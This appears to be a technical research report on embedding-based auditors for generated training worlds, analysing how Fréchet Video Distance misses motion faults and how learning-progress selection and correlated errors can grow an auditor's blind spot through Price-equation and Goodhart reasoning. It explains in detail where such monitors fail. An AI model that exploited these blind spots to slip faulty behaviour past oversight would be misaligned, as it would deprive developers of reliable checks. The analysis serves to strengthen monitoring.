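For worlds generated as video, the most thoroughly studied embedding measure is the Fréchet Video Distance. It compares two whole sets of clips, so it cannot flag a single world, but it relies on the same kind of embedding that an auditor would use. It describes each set by its average embedding and its covariance matrix, and then computes

FVD = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr[Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½]

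with μᵣ and Σᵣ for the real clips and μ₉ and Σ₉ for the generated ones. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value means that the two sets are more alike. The embeddings traditionally come from I3D.

In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) tested how much this distance responds to motion. They made two damaged copies of the same real videos. In one copy, every frame of a clip had the same warping or blur. In the other, the damage was about equally strong but changed at random from frame to frame, so the clip flickered badly. A separate measure for still images confirmed that individual frames were equally poor in both copies. The flicker raised the Fréchet Video Distance by only 3.6% to 35.7%, depending on the dataset.

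They also tried removing motion. They generated 16,384 clips with each of several video models, froze every clip by repeating its first frame 16 times, and then chose 2,048 of the frozen clips to minimize the distance. The distance was 32% to 55% lower than for frozen clips chosen at random. For one model of drifting skies, the chosen frozen clips scored 115.55, better than the 157.13 for its moving clips. This search targeted the metric directly, whereas learning-progress selection never targets the auditor. The result still shows that sets with no motion can score well, and a selection process with some other aim might choose such sets too.

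Ge and colleagues traced the weakness to I3D's training. A network can recognize someone playing the saxophone in the training videos just by spotting the saxophone, so it can ignore how the musician moves. When VideoMAE-v2 replaced I3D, the same search through frozen clips lowered the distance by only 5% to 13%. The version of VideoMAE-v2 in that test had extra training on videos that show similar objects and differ mainly in how people move them. It was at least three times as sensitive to flicker as a version with extra training on ordinary action videos.

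### What newer encoders and metrics improved

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the Fréchet distance into contributions from separate directions in the embedding. They rebuilt the flicker test and identified the directions most affected by the damage to each frame and those most affected by the flicker. For motion blur, the table gives the share of the flickering clips' total distance along the top direction of each kind.

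| Encoder | Appearance direction | Flicker direction |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 33% | 2% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 6% | 47% |

The newer encoder, VideoMAE-v2, reversed the order, though the change was milder for clips from a real video generator. Over the top ten directions, appearance accounted for 29% of the I3D distance and flicker for 15%, while each accounted for just under 10% of the VideoMAE-v2 distance. So a better encoder gives motion more weight relative to appearance in practice, but most of the distance still comes from neither set of directions.

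Lee and Kim found a similar concentration in still images. One direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of the distance between generated images and real photographs, and it mainly reflected how simple the composition was. If such a direction dominated an auditor's distance measure, the auditor would flag many sparse rooms for review but few faulty doors.

Other recent metrics measure motion separately. *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation* (2026) supplements the older distance with the Fréchet Video Motion Distance, which follows points through each clip and compares their velocities and accelerations with those in real video. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026), a test suite for robotics world models, compares embeddings from V-JEPA, a newer video encoder, without assuming that they follow a bell curve. It adds separate scores for flicker, smoothness and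 the amount of motion.

The choice among these metrics can decide which world model looks better. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026) reports tests of a gameplay-generating model at different temperature settings. The Fréchet Video Distance and another visual metric, JEDi, gave better scores at high temperatures, while the motion metric gave better scores at low ones. The paper attributes this difference to the first two measuring visual similarity and the third measuring the accuracy of motion.

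The older metric is still in use. *SCOPE* (2026), which presents a world model for first-person shooter games, reports the Fréchet Video Distance with I3D embeddings, along with V-JEPA similarity and a motion score. *MAD* (2026) reports the distance for generated driving scenes but warns that it may not match what people prefer.

Even a good motion metric may not detect bad physics. The motion score in *SCOPE* penalizes abrupt changes in image motion, on the theory that these look like jitter. But a mug that hits a closed door should stop abruptly, and one that glides through the door moves more smoothly, so the faulty apartment could score higher than the sound one.

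### What the agent learns from

An agent needs very little of what these encoders record. As Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, point out, researchers in reinforcement learning often define a world model narrowly, by two functions:

next state: *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

reward: *R*(*r*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

An agent's training depends on the environment's rules and reward, both written as probabilities given the state *s*ₜ and the agent's action *a*ₜ. Appearance matters to the extent that it helps the agent recognize its state.

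The faulty apartment differs from a sound one in *T* only when the robot presses a mug hard against a closed door. The auditor can detect this only if the footage shows that action. A video of the robot opening the door properly looks the same in both apartments, so no encoder could use it to tell them apart. A fault in *R* is even harder to detect from video. If an apartment gives the full reward when the robot merely touches the cupboard, every frame may still look normal. A learning-progress score is calculated from rewards, so selection might favor such worlds for a property the auditor never sees.

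Current world models can generate scenes that look good but have bad dynamics. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) tested whether events in a generated world continue while they are out of view. In each of the 225 tasks, a process such as water pouring into a glass begins, is hidden by an obstruction or a camera turn, and then comes back into view. Automatic judges built on Gemini checked whether the process had advanced, the physics was plausible and the scene had stayed coherent.

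Each of the nine models in the main comparison passed every check in fewer than 10% of cases. HY-WorldPlay, whose camera the user can steer, had the highest coherence, at 88.2%. When the camera turned back, the scene was intact, but the process had advanced in 0.0% of the model's clips. A household robot trained in such a world could learn that it is safe to leave a tap running while the robot is facing away.

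Some models failed more visibly. Genie 3 kept the scene coherent in only 27.3% of its clips, and an auditor might well flag many of the rest. Ma and colleagues did not run an embedding auditor, so we can only infer how many of the frozen worlds would pass one. Some might pass, because a coherent room with a half-full glass resembles many ordinary rooms with half-full glasses. The test predates Genie 4, which may do better.

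### Checking worlds made of code

Worlds made of code have no appearance to skew their embeddings, but the developer still has to decide which parts to embed. Agent World Model checked in two ways whether its 1,000 generated environments were truly different from one another.

While generating scenarios, Wang and colleagues used embeddings to identify near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity limit of 0.85. They then embedded each finished environment's scenario description, database layout and tool specification together, and measured the average distance between pairs of environments. This average stayed stable as the collection grew, which suggests that later environments were not just variations on earlier ones.

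They then compared the code directly. They converted each function into a tree that represents its grammatical structure, and looked for pairs of functions in different environments whose trees were at least 50% similar. They found none. They also measured word overlap by the Jaccard index:

overlap = distinct tokens in both files ÷ distinct tokens in either file

The overlap in tokens (the names, symbols and keywords in the code) averaged 0.183 and never exceeded 0.324. Some of it probably comes from keywords that all programs in the same language share. This check makes the comparison of descriptions more convincing, because an encoder that exaggerated the differences between descriptions would not affect a comparison of code.

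The team's own figures suggest the embedding measure would be bad at finding faults. The researchers had three language models generate 100 environments each and counted the bugs.

| Generator | Average embedding distance | Environments with bugs | Bugs per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 83% | 2.70 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.31 | 89% | 2.11 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.35 | 100% | 3.82 |

The embedding distance hardly changed between generators, and it was highest for the one with the most bugs. Three generators are too few to establish a relationship, and distance between generated worlds is not the same as distance from a reference set. Many of the bugs are also minor. Wang and colleagues note that a bug may affect only a few tools in unusual cases, and only about 4% of attempts during training ran into an environment error. Still, there is reason to expect little connection between embedding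 distance and bugs. When the team inspected its environments by hand, 44% of the bugs came from inputs that the code failed to handle, such as missing values. Those bugs are in the code that runs each tool, and the embedding covered only the descriptions and specifications.

Comparing code might not expose such faults either. Suppose a mock shop refuses to sell the last item in stock because its code has a "less than" sign where it needs "less than or equal to." If both signs appear elsewhere in the file, the buggy and correct versions contain the same set of distinct tokens, so their overlap is 1. Two other shops might have no functions in common but share a bug, such as refunding the same order twice.

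## How selection for learning progress can change what the auditor sees

The encoder and the distance formula determine which worlds fall into the blind spot. The agent trains in those worlds more or less often depending on their scores. A short calculation gives the size of this effect for any score and any auditor.

### The selection formula

Suppose a generator produces each world *w* with probability *p*(*w*), and a developer keeps worlds in proportion to a score *s*(*w*) that is never negative. (Earlier formulas used *s* for a state. Here it is a score.) After selection, the probability of each world is

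*p*′(*w*) = *p*(*w*)*s*(*w*) / E[*s*]

where E means the average over everything the generator produces. Dividing by the average score makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Now take any numerical property *f*, such as the number of windows in an apartment. Its average after selection is E[*sf*]/E[*s*], so the change in its average is

E[*sf*]/E[*s*] − E[*f*] = (E[*sf*] − E[*s*]E[*f*]) / E[*s*] = Cov(*s*, *f*) / E[*s*]

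Cov is the covariance, which is positive when worlds with high scores tend to have more of the property. If apartments with many windows happen to get high scores, the robot will train in apartments with more windows, even though nobody requested this.

Biologists call this the selection term of the Price equation, after George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory and published it in 1970. In biology, *s* is an organism's fitness and *f* is any trait. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the full equation, which has a second term:

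E[*s*] × change in average *f* = Cov(*s*, *f*) + E[*s*Δ*f*]

Δ*f* is the difference in the property between a parent and its offspring. It is zero under replay, because the agent returns to the same world. It may be nonzero when a generator edits or rewrites worlds, since the change could repair a faulty door or introduce a new fault.

The derivation isn't specific to living things, and Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the same equation to describe gradient descent, Bayesian updating and other learning algorithms. Some critics call the equation an empty tautology. Gardner accepts that it is an identity and can't be used to make predictions by itself, but values it as a general definition of selection. A developer can use it to identify which quantity to measure, but not to work out whether faulty apartments will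 score highly.

To apply it to the blind spot, *B*, let *f* be 1 for a world in the blind spot and 0 for any other. The average of *f* is then the blind-spot share, P(*B*), and the covariance is P(*B*)(E[*s*|*B*] − E[*s*]), where E[*s*|*B*] is the average score inside the blind spot. Substituting these into the formula gives

P′(*B*) / P(*B*) = E[*s*|*B*] / E[*s*]

The share of worlds in the blind spot grows exactly when those worlds score above the average for all worlds. If they score 10% above that average, their share grows by 10%.

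This formula has no term for an intention or for the auditor's objective. The auditor affects it only by determining which worlds belong to *B*.

The formula does not identify a cause either. As *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out, a trait may produce high fitness, high fitness may produce the trait, or some third factor may produce both. A permeable cupboard door might raise an apartment's score by giving the robot an easy way to succeed. Or the generator might tend to put permeable doors in apartments that score well because of their layout. The blind-spot share rises by the same amount in both cases, but in the second the faulty doors contribute nothing to learning, so the developer could repair them without reducing it.

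In the formula, *s* must be the weight a world finally receives, which can differ a lot from its raw score under rank-based replay. With a cutoff, *s* is 1 for worlds that pass and 0 for the rest, so the blind spot grows if the worlds in it pass more often than average.

### One round of replay

Suppose 1% of a generator's worlds are in the blind spot. They have an average score of 0.20, and the other worlds average 0.16. These are roughly the learnability scores of worlds that the agent solves 72% and 80% of the time. The overall average is

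E[*s*] = 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.16 = 0.1604

and the share after selection is

P′(*B*) = 0.01 × 0.20 / 0.1604 = 1.25%

Güzel and colleagues mixed selected and random starting states equally. With that mixture, the blind-spot share would be the average of 1.25% and 1%, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 episodes the agent would enter the blind spot about 112 times instead of 100.

The effect stays small however long training lasts, because the world model is frozen and each new selection starts from the same 1%. A larger gap in scores would produce a larger shift, but with a gap this small, a developer could reasonably ignore the problem.

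### Many rounds of generator updates

The result is very different if the developer retrains the generator on the selected worlds, because each round of selection then starts where the last one ended. The easiest way to follow this is through the odds, meaning the share of worlds inside the blind spot divided by the share outside. Each round multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.16, or 1.25:

odds after *n* rounds = (1/99) × 1.25ⁿ

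After 20 rounds the odds are about 0.88, so the blind spot makes up about 47% of the generator's output.

*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) explains that the equation describes one step and lacks the information needed to follow a population through many. The 47% therefore also depends on the assumptions that the average scores stay at 0.20 and 0.16 and that the retrained generator reproduces the selected mixture exactly.

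Work on image generators supports the compounding itself. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyzed a loop in which a model generates *K* candidate images, a chooser picks one with a probability that rises with its reward, and the next model trains on the chosen images. When *K* is large, each round multiplies an image's probability by *e*ʳ, where *r* is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When *K* is small, the change is gentler because no image's probability can grow more than *K*-fold in one round.

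In another of their experiments, a property that the reward did not measure changed. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes, such as airplanes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500 to train the next version. The reward was a classifier's confidence in its answer, whichever class it chose. The class proportions still became more unequal from round to round, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Three separate runs gave similar results, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

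This is good evidence that selection can change a property nobody selected for. But it does not show that an auditor would miss such a change, since an encoder can easily distinguish an airplane from a frog.

Some world generators also learn from their own selected output. In *GenEnv*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to write tasks and another to solve them. After each pass, they retrained the task writer on its own tasks, giving more weight to those with a success rate near 50% and leaving out any batch with a success rate below 40% or above 60%. If 30% of blind-spot tasks and 24% of other tasks fell inside that band, this cutoff alone would multiply the odds that a task is in the blind spot by 1.25 per pass. Over the ten passes that Guo's team ran, the blind spot's share of tasks would rise from 1% to 8.6%.

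Changes can build up over time even when the language model is fixed. In *SimWorld Studio*, the coding agent's weights never change, but the mix of scenes shifts between rounds as the agent adapts to the learner. The simple formula for the odds would not apply exactly, because the agent writes new scenes instead of copying old ones in proportion to their scores.

All of this can happen even when the scores are inaccurate. Guo and colleagues prove an upper bound on how often noisy success rates put two kinds of task in the wrong order. For tasks that the agent solves 72% and 80% of the time, the bound guarantees the right order with 95% confidence only after about 3,100 attempts at each. Yet with ten attempts per task, the estimated learnability averages 90% of its true value for both kinds, so the ratio between the averages stays the same. A developer who weights thousands of worlds by their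 scores can therefore shift the mixture toward one kind, even without being able to tell which of two worlds deserves the higher score.

### Why the advantage should fade

The 47% figure is an upper bound for an advantage that starts at 1.25 and never grows. In practice, the advantage should shrink, because a world's learning-progress score falls once the agent has learned what it can from that world. Guo and colleagues describe this effect in their system. When the agent improves at a family of tasks, its success rate moves out of the target band, and the task writer gets less reward for producing those tasks.

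Suppose the agent solves 72% of blind-spot worlds at first and gets better at them, while new, harder worlds keep its success rate elsewhere at 80%. The blind spot loses its advantage when its success rate reaches 80%. If the rate rises to 95%, the learnability score falls to about 0.05, and selection starts to remove these worlds. A blind spot that had grown to 3.0% in five rounds would fall to just under 1% in the next round.

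The table compares three cases. In the second, the advantage shrinks by a fifth each round, so the odds grow by 25%, then 20%, then 16%. In the third, the advantage stays constant, but half the worlds used to retrain the generator come from its original version.

| Rounds | Constant advantage | Fading advantage | Half from the original generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
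| 10 | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 46.7% | 3.1% | 1.3% |

Fading keeps the share near 3%, and adding original worlds works even better. Adding original data also helped in the CIFAR-10 experiment. When Ferbach and colleagues used two-thirds real photographs and one-third selected images, the classes stayed about equally common and the average reward still rose. *GenEnv* has a related safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original task writer. This kind of safeguard only limits change, so it would not remove faults that the original generator already had.

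Falling scores are also less reassuring when the fault teaches a bad habit. A faulty apartment's score falls because the robot has learned to push mugs through doors, which is what the designers wanted to prevent. The robot may keep the habit after the apartment is removed, so the number of faulty worlds at the end of training may be a poor measure of how much harm they did earlier.

The advantage could also last if the generator keeps producing new versions of the fault that the agent has not yet mastered, or if success depends on luck and never settles. It could even grow if scores vary within the blind spot. Suppose half of the blind-spot worlds score 0.24 and half score 0.16. Their average is still 0.20, but the higher-scoring half multiplies faster and raises the average. With no fading, and every other world still at 0.16, the blind spot would reach 94% after 20 rounds instead of 47%.

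Over many rounds, the highest scores in each group matter more than the averages. *SIFR* (2026), which studies reward-based training of image generators, warns that repeated reweighting concentrates a model's output near the highest rewards until its variety collapses. If other worlds score as high as those in the blind spot, they will compete with them for a place in the generated set. Using more than one score may also help. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) analyzes a loop that randomly picks one of two rewards each time it selects a sample, so a sample that does poorly under one reward can survive under the other.

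### What happens to the flag rate

Selection can also change how many worlds the auditor flags. Suppose the auditor flagged 5% of worlds before selection, and the developer now keeps the 10% with the highest learning-progress scores. Suppose also that the learning-progress and typicality scores both follow bell curves, with a weak correlation of 0.3, so that one score accounts for only 9% of the variance in the other.

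The kept worlds have learning-progress scores about 1.75 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.3, their typicality scores are therefore higher by 0.3 × 1.75, or about 0.53 standard deviations, on average. This puts the flagging threshold 2.17 standard deviations below the average for the kept worlds, compared with 1.64 below the average before selection. The spread also narrows slightly, and the auditor flags only about 1.2% of the kept worlds. If the correlation is −0.3, typicality scores fall instead and the auditor flags about 12%.

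The same shift affects the catch rate. The next table assumes that 4% of worlds are faulty before and after selection, that the auditor originally flagged 25% of them, and that the two scores have the same correlation among faulty worlds as among the rest.

| Correlation between the scores | All worlds flagged | Faulty worlds flagged | Blind-spot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2% | 11% | 3.6% |
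| 0 | 5% | 25% | 3.0% |
| −0.3 | 12% | 44% | 2.2% |

With the positive correlation, the blind spot grows by a fifth even though faulty worlds are no more common than before. This agrees with the earlier formula. Blind-spot worlds look typical by definition, so if typical-looking worlds have higher scores, blind-spot worlds will too.

A falling catch rate can do only limited harm. If the auditor originally caught a quarter of the faulty worlds, losing all of those catches would raise the blind-spot share from 3% to 4%. A rise in the number of faulty worlds has no such limit, and it can outweigh a better catch rate. If the correlation is −0.3, the auditor catches 44% of faulty worlds. But if selection also doubles their share from 4% to 8%, the blind spot grows from 3% to about 4.5%, and the flag rate more than doubles.

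A developer therefore cannot use a rise or fall in the flag rate to infer whether the blind spot has grown or shrunk. The flag rate depends mainly on how learning-progress scores relate to typicality across all worlds, while the blind spot depends on the scores of a small group of worlds.

### Reasons to expect more typical worlds

The correlation might be positive because the agent and the auditor use similar pretrained features. If both use CLIP, for instance, worlds familiar to one will tend to be familiar to the other, and the agent may do better in them.

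Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured this connection for image recognition. They tested CLIP on sketches of everyday objects and used CLIP embeddings to find the most similar training image for each sketch. CLIP named the object correctly 35% of the time when the sketch had no close match (a cosine similarity of 0.38), and up to 69% of the time when the training data contained near-duplicates. Removing the training images most similar to the test images reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number at random.

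Similarity was only part of the explanation, though. Removing only the images that were closer to the test set than any ImageNet image was lowered CLIP's performance just slightly. An agent's success might likewise depend on much more than how familiar a world looks.

A higher success rate does not always mean a higher learning-progress score. The table applies two of the earlier formulas to the two success rates from the sketch test.

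| | Success rate | Learnability | Positive value loss if the agent always predicts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close match | 35% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Near-duplicate | 69% | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Learnability slightly favors the unfamiliar images, while positive value loss strongly favors the familiar ones. CLIP was recognizing objects rather than learning to act, so these figures only illustrate how the choice of score can reverse which images are favored. But they fit the earlier finding that positive value loss often favors worlds the agent has nearly solved. If those are also the most familiar worlds, selecting by positive value loss should lower the auditor's flag rate.

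The generator may also make the selected worlds look typical to the auditor. Güzel and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of imagined worlds depends on the diversity of the world model's training data. Far from that data, the model is more likely to produce incoherent scenes, in which an agent may never succeed and so may have nothing to learn. Using a score to remove such scenes will favor worlds that resemble the training data. If the developer took the auditor's reference set from the same data, those worlds will also resemble the reference set.

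Removing useless scenes improves the training set, but it may also remove many of the faults the auditor could catch, so that subtle faults make up a larger share of those left. For example, a robot probably can't learn in an apartment where the walls keep dissolving, but it can still learn in one where things can pass through a closed cupboard door.

### Reasons to expect less typical worlds

Some methods deliberately look for novelty. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes OMNI-EPIC, which filters new environments by how interesting they are, and Agent-World, which tries new combinations of tools and database contents to expose what an agent cannot yet do. A world that is interesting because it differs from earlier ones will often differ from the reference set too. A novelty filter is an addition to learning-progress selection, so its effect on the flag rate is separate.

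Learning progress alone can have a similar effect, because an improving agent needs harder worlds. In *GenEnv*, the average length of the required answers rose from 137 to 204 tokens (words or parts of words) by the sixth pass, and the task descriptions also became longer. Guo and colleagues interpret this as rising difficulty, though length measures difficulty imperfectly. A text encoder might place these longer tasks further from a reference set of early ones.

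Changes in difficulty can also be visible in images. In Imagined Autocurricula, sample frames from early in training show direct paths and simple corridors, while later frames show crowded obstacle courses and intricate mazes. An auditor might flag the later frames if its reference set contained mostly easy levels. But all these scenes start from recorded play, so a reference set drawn from the full recordings would include hard levels, and the auditor might flag none of the later frames.

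Visible model errors can push in the same direction. In Imagined Autocurricula, for example, the flickering mug can earn an apartment a high score, and an encoder sensitive to motion may flag the flicker. If it does, selection makes the fault more common but also sends more examples of it to a reviewer, so the auditor works as intended.

The direction may also change during training. The agent in *GenEnv* solved only 13.8% of its tasks at first, so the early updates favored easier ones. Once its success rate settled around 50%, keeping it there required harder tasks. If easy tasks look more ordinary, the flag rate would fall at first and rise later. The evidence for either direction is indirect, since none of these experiments included an embedding auditor. The direction will probably depend on the score, the reference set and the stage of training.

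### Properties unrelated to the score

Many properties have no systematic relationship with learning progress. For example, the color of the kitchen tiles probably does not affect how fast a robot learns to put away a mug. If a property's covariance with the score is zero, selection can change how common it is only by chance.

A random sample of 10,000 worlds from a generator with a 1% blind spot contains 100 blind-spot worlds on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. The single round of replay worked out above added 12, so a developer who looked at one such sample could not tell that increase from chance.

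The variation is larger when the agent trains on a few worlds many times. With the rank-based weights described earlier, a store of 100 levels varies about as much as a sample of 16 equally weighted levels. If 10% of the generator's levels had tiles of an unusual color, the share of training time spent on those levels would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

Chance changes also accumulate when a generator trains on its own output. Suppose each round keeps 2,500 worlds, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the retrained generator reproduces their proportions exactly, and the score neither favors nor disfavors a blind spot that starts at 1% of worlds. After 20 rounds, the blind spot's share would still average 1% across many runs. In a single run, the standard deviation would be about 0.9 percentage points, so the share might nearly double or fall almost to zero by chance. Gardner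 separates chance from selection in the equation by replacing the number of offspring each parent actually had with the expected number. For a developer, this means comparing averages over several runs.

### A deletion that hid a PCR target

A mutation in SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, spread for reasons unrelated to testing but happened to interfere with a test. PCR tests for the virus detect chosen stretches of its genetic material. The TaqPath test targets three stretches, including one in the gene for the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The mutation deletes six genetic letters from that gene, which removes the protein's 69th and 70th building blocks and prevents the test from detecting its spike target.

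According to *Reality check*, the deletion became common with the Alpha variant, which spread rapidly in late 2020 and was the main cause of widespread failures of this target. *Recurrent emergence of SARS-CoV-2 spike deletion H69/V70* (Meng, Kemp and colleagues, 2021) found in laboratory experiments that the deletion makes the virus more infectious but does not help it escape antibodies. Restoring the two missing building blocks to Alpha's spike protein made it worse at entering cells. Higher infectivity is a reason for the deletion to spread that is unrelated to PCR.

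In principle, a test can favor variants it misses, because people who wrongly test negative may go on infecting others. That is unlikely to explain this case. The other two targets still worked, so infected patients did not get a false negative diagnosis, according to *Two-step strategy for the identification of SARS-CoV-2 variant of concern 202012/01* (Bal, Destras and colleagues, 2021).

The mismatch between the targets even became useful. Bal's team reviewed 9,266 positive tests from Lyon and found 59 in which the spike target had failed. They sequenced 36 of those samples, and all had the deletion. Laboratories in France then began sequencing any sample with this pattern and within days confirmed the country's first case of Alpha. An embedding auditor that produces only one typicality score has no second measurement to compare it with.

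The signal arose by luck and was specific to the deletion. *Multiplex qPCR discriminates variants of concern to enhance global surveillance of SARS-CoV-2* notes that other variants can carry the same deletion, so a failed spike target did not prove that a sample was Alpha. The pattern also did not reveal the variants first detected in South Africa and Brazil, which lacked the deletion, so all three targets worked and the results looked ordinary.

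## Which Goodhart effects apply to a monitor that nobody optimizes

The deletion in the virus's spike gene made the virus more infectious and, as a side effect, disabled a PCR target, without anyone trying to defeat the test. Goodhart's law usually describes measures that people deliberately push up. In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If developers select worlds only for learning progress, the auditor's typicality score never becomes a target. It can still lose its meaning, but only in some of the ways that the law covers.

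### Four types and two scores

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They expand on four types that Garrabrant had proposed earlier:

- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing high values of the proxy also chooses large errors.
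- **Extremal:** selection moves into a region where the proxy's old relationship with the goal does not hold.
- **Causal:** somebody intervenes in the system and breaks the link that made the proxy informative.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals of its own, makes the relationship collapse.

These definitions describe a proxy that somebody optimizes. Training worlds have two proxies, and the developer optimizes only one of them. Let *V* be how suitable a world is for training in the designers' judgment, with any hidden property counting against it. *U* is the learning-progress score, which the developer selects for, and *M* is the typicality score, which only estimates *V*. (Earlier formulas used *U* for an agent's total reward and *V* for its value estimate.)

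The four types apply directly to *U*. Extending them to *M* is an inference beyond the paper's definitions, and it works only where something connects the auditor's errors to the selection for *U*. That connection differs for each type.

### Regressional effects

The simplest model treats each score as the goal plus an error:

*U* = *V* + *e*ᵤ

*M* = *V* + *e*ₘ

Suppose *V* and the two errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and neither error depends on *V*. The developer keeps the 10% of worlds with the highest *U*. Their average *U* is 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.755 × √2 = 2.48. Half of the variance in *U* comes from *V* and half from the error, so each contributes 1.24 on average. The kept worlds are better than the rest, but by only half as much as the gap in their learning-progress scores.

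The auditor's errors still average zero among the kept worlds if they are independent of the errors in *U*. In that case, *M* averages 1.24, the same as *V*. The usual reason for having a second measure is that a developer can choose with one and use the other to find out how good the choices were.

If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the error in *U* carries over to *M*:

average *M* = 1.24 + 0.5 × 1.24 = 1.86

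Before selection, *V* and *M* both average 0, and their correlation is 0.71. The auditor now overstates the improvement by 50%, although nobody selected for *M*. The table gives the results for other correlations.

| Correlation between the errors | Average *V* of kept worlds | Average *M* of kept worlds | Correlation of *M* with *V* among kept worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.24 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
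| 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.86 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 2.48 | 0.38 |

With independent errors, the correlation between *M* and *V* still falls, from 0.71 to 0.61, because the kept worlds differ less in *V* and the same amount of error hides more of the difference. This is arguably not a Goodhart effect, since the auditor itself is no worse. On average, a kept world gets the same *M* as a rejected world with the same *V*.

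That defense fails when the errors are positively correlated. Among equally suitable worlds, the kept ones then get higher typicality scores than the rejected ones. A threshold set before selection will let through more unsuitable worlds than the developer expects.

### How the two scores can come to share errors

The apartment where a mug passes through the cupboard door has a low *V*. If the robot is still learning the trick, the apartment may have a high *U*, and its still frames give it an ordinary *M*. Both scores overrate the apartment, even though one uses rewards and the other pictures. Any fault that lowers neither score has this effect, so the errors can be correlated without any shared code or data. The errors are also largest where *V* is low, which violates the simple model's assumption that they do not depend on *V*.

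Similar training can also produce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many language models and found that more accurate models had more similar errors. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

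These models all answered the same questions, whereas a learning-progress score and a typicality score come from quite different calculations, so their errors may have much less in common. The comparison is closest when the agent and the auditor use the same pretrained encoder. If that encoder does not encode a difference, the agent will not adjust its behavior to it and the auditor will not flag it.

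A third source is easier to fix. If the developer calculates *U* from an episode and embeds frames from the same episode, a chance event can affect both scores. For example, the robot might start in a well-lit corner, where it does better and the frames look more ordinary.

Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, measured how large such an effect can be, using 262 past experiments on customers. Companies often judge an experiment by a quick measure because the outcome they care about takes too long to observe. When the quick measure was chosen in the standard way, the resulting decisions had an apparent benefit of 0.562 if the same customers supplied both the quick measure and the final outcome, compared with 0.249 if different customers supplied them.

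A developer can likewise calculate *U* from some episodes and *M* from others, which avoids having to subtract an estimate of their shared error. Provenzano found that the more of the shared error a correction removed, the worse the ranking of quick measures became, because that error carried real information about which measures were good. Using separate episodes does not help detect faults that both scores miss in every episode.

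Adding more auditors does not solve this problem either. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, studied groups of automatic judges. If the errors of *k* judges have equal variance and an average correlation of *r*, then averaging their scores reduces the error only as much as a smaller number of independent judges would:

effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

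Four judges with a correlation of 0.5 between them count as only 1.6 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise that number above 2. In a test, four real reward models counted as about 1.5 independent ones.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone are not enough to detect an error that all the judges share. Suppose every auditor overrates apartments with permeable doors by one point. The scores would be the same if those apartments really were one point better, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. Agreement among auditors is therefore weak evidence that a world is sound. The developer needs outside evidence, such as a record of which objects passed through each other.

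### Extremal effects

A proxy can also fail because selection reaches worlds unlike those anybody tested it on. Suppose *U* and *V* follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, but only combinations within a distance of 3 from the center are possible. The average *V* is 0.80 in worlds with a *U* of 1 and 1.44 in worlds with a *U* of 2. It then falls to 1.28 at 2.5, 0.58 at 2.9, and 0 at 3, where no other value is possible. A developer who had seen only worlds with a *U* below 2 would have no reason to expect the decline.

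In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's two versions of the extremal type, people had too few observations, or used too simple a model, to learn the true relationship. An auditor's reference set could easily have this weakness. If a fault occurs in 0.2% of worlds and reviewers examine 200 worlds, they have a 67% chance of never seeing it. If they miss it and selection later makes it common, the developer will be relying on the auditor without knowing whether it can detect the fault.

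In the other version, the relationship changes. The paper's example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. For the auditor, the limit might be how crowded an apartment is. Suppose the reference apartments are sparsely furnished, and 99% of those that look ordinary have sound physics. As the robot improves, the apartments with the highest learning-progress scores may be full of objects that touch one another, which is where a world model is most likely to get the physics wrong. If only 90% of the ordinary-looking crowded apartments are sound, a crowded apartment is ten times as likely to have unsound physics as a sparse one with the same typicality score.

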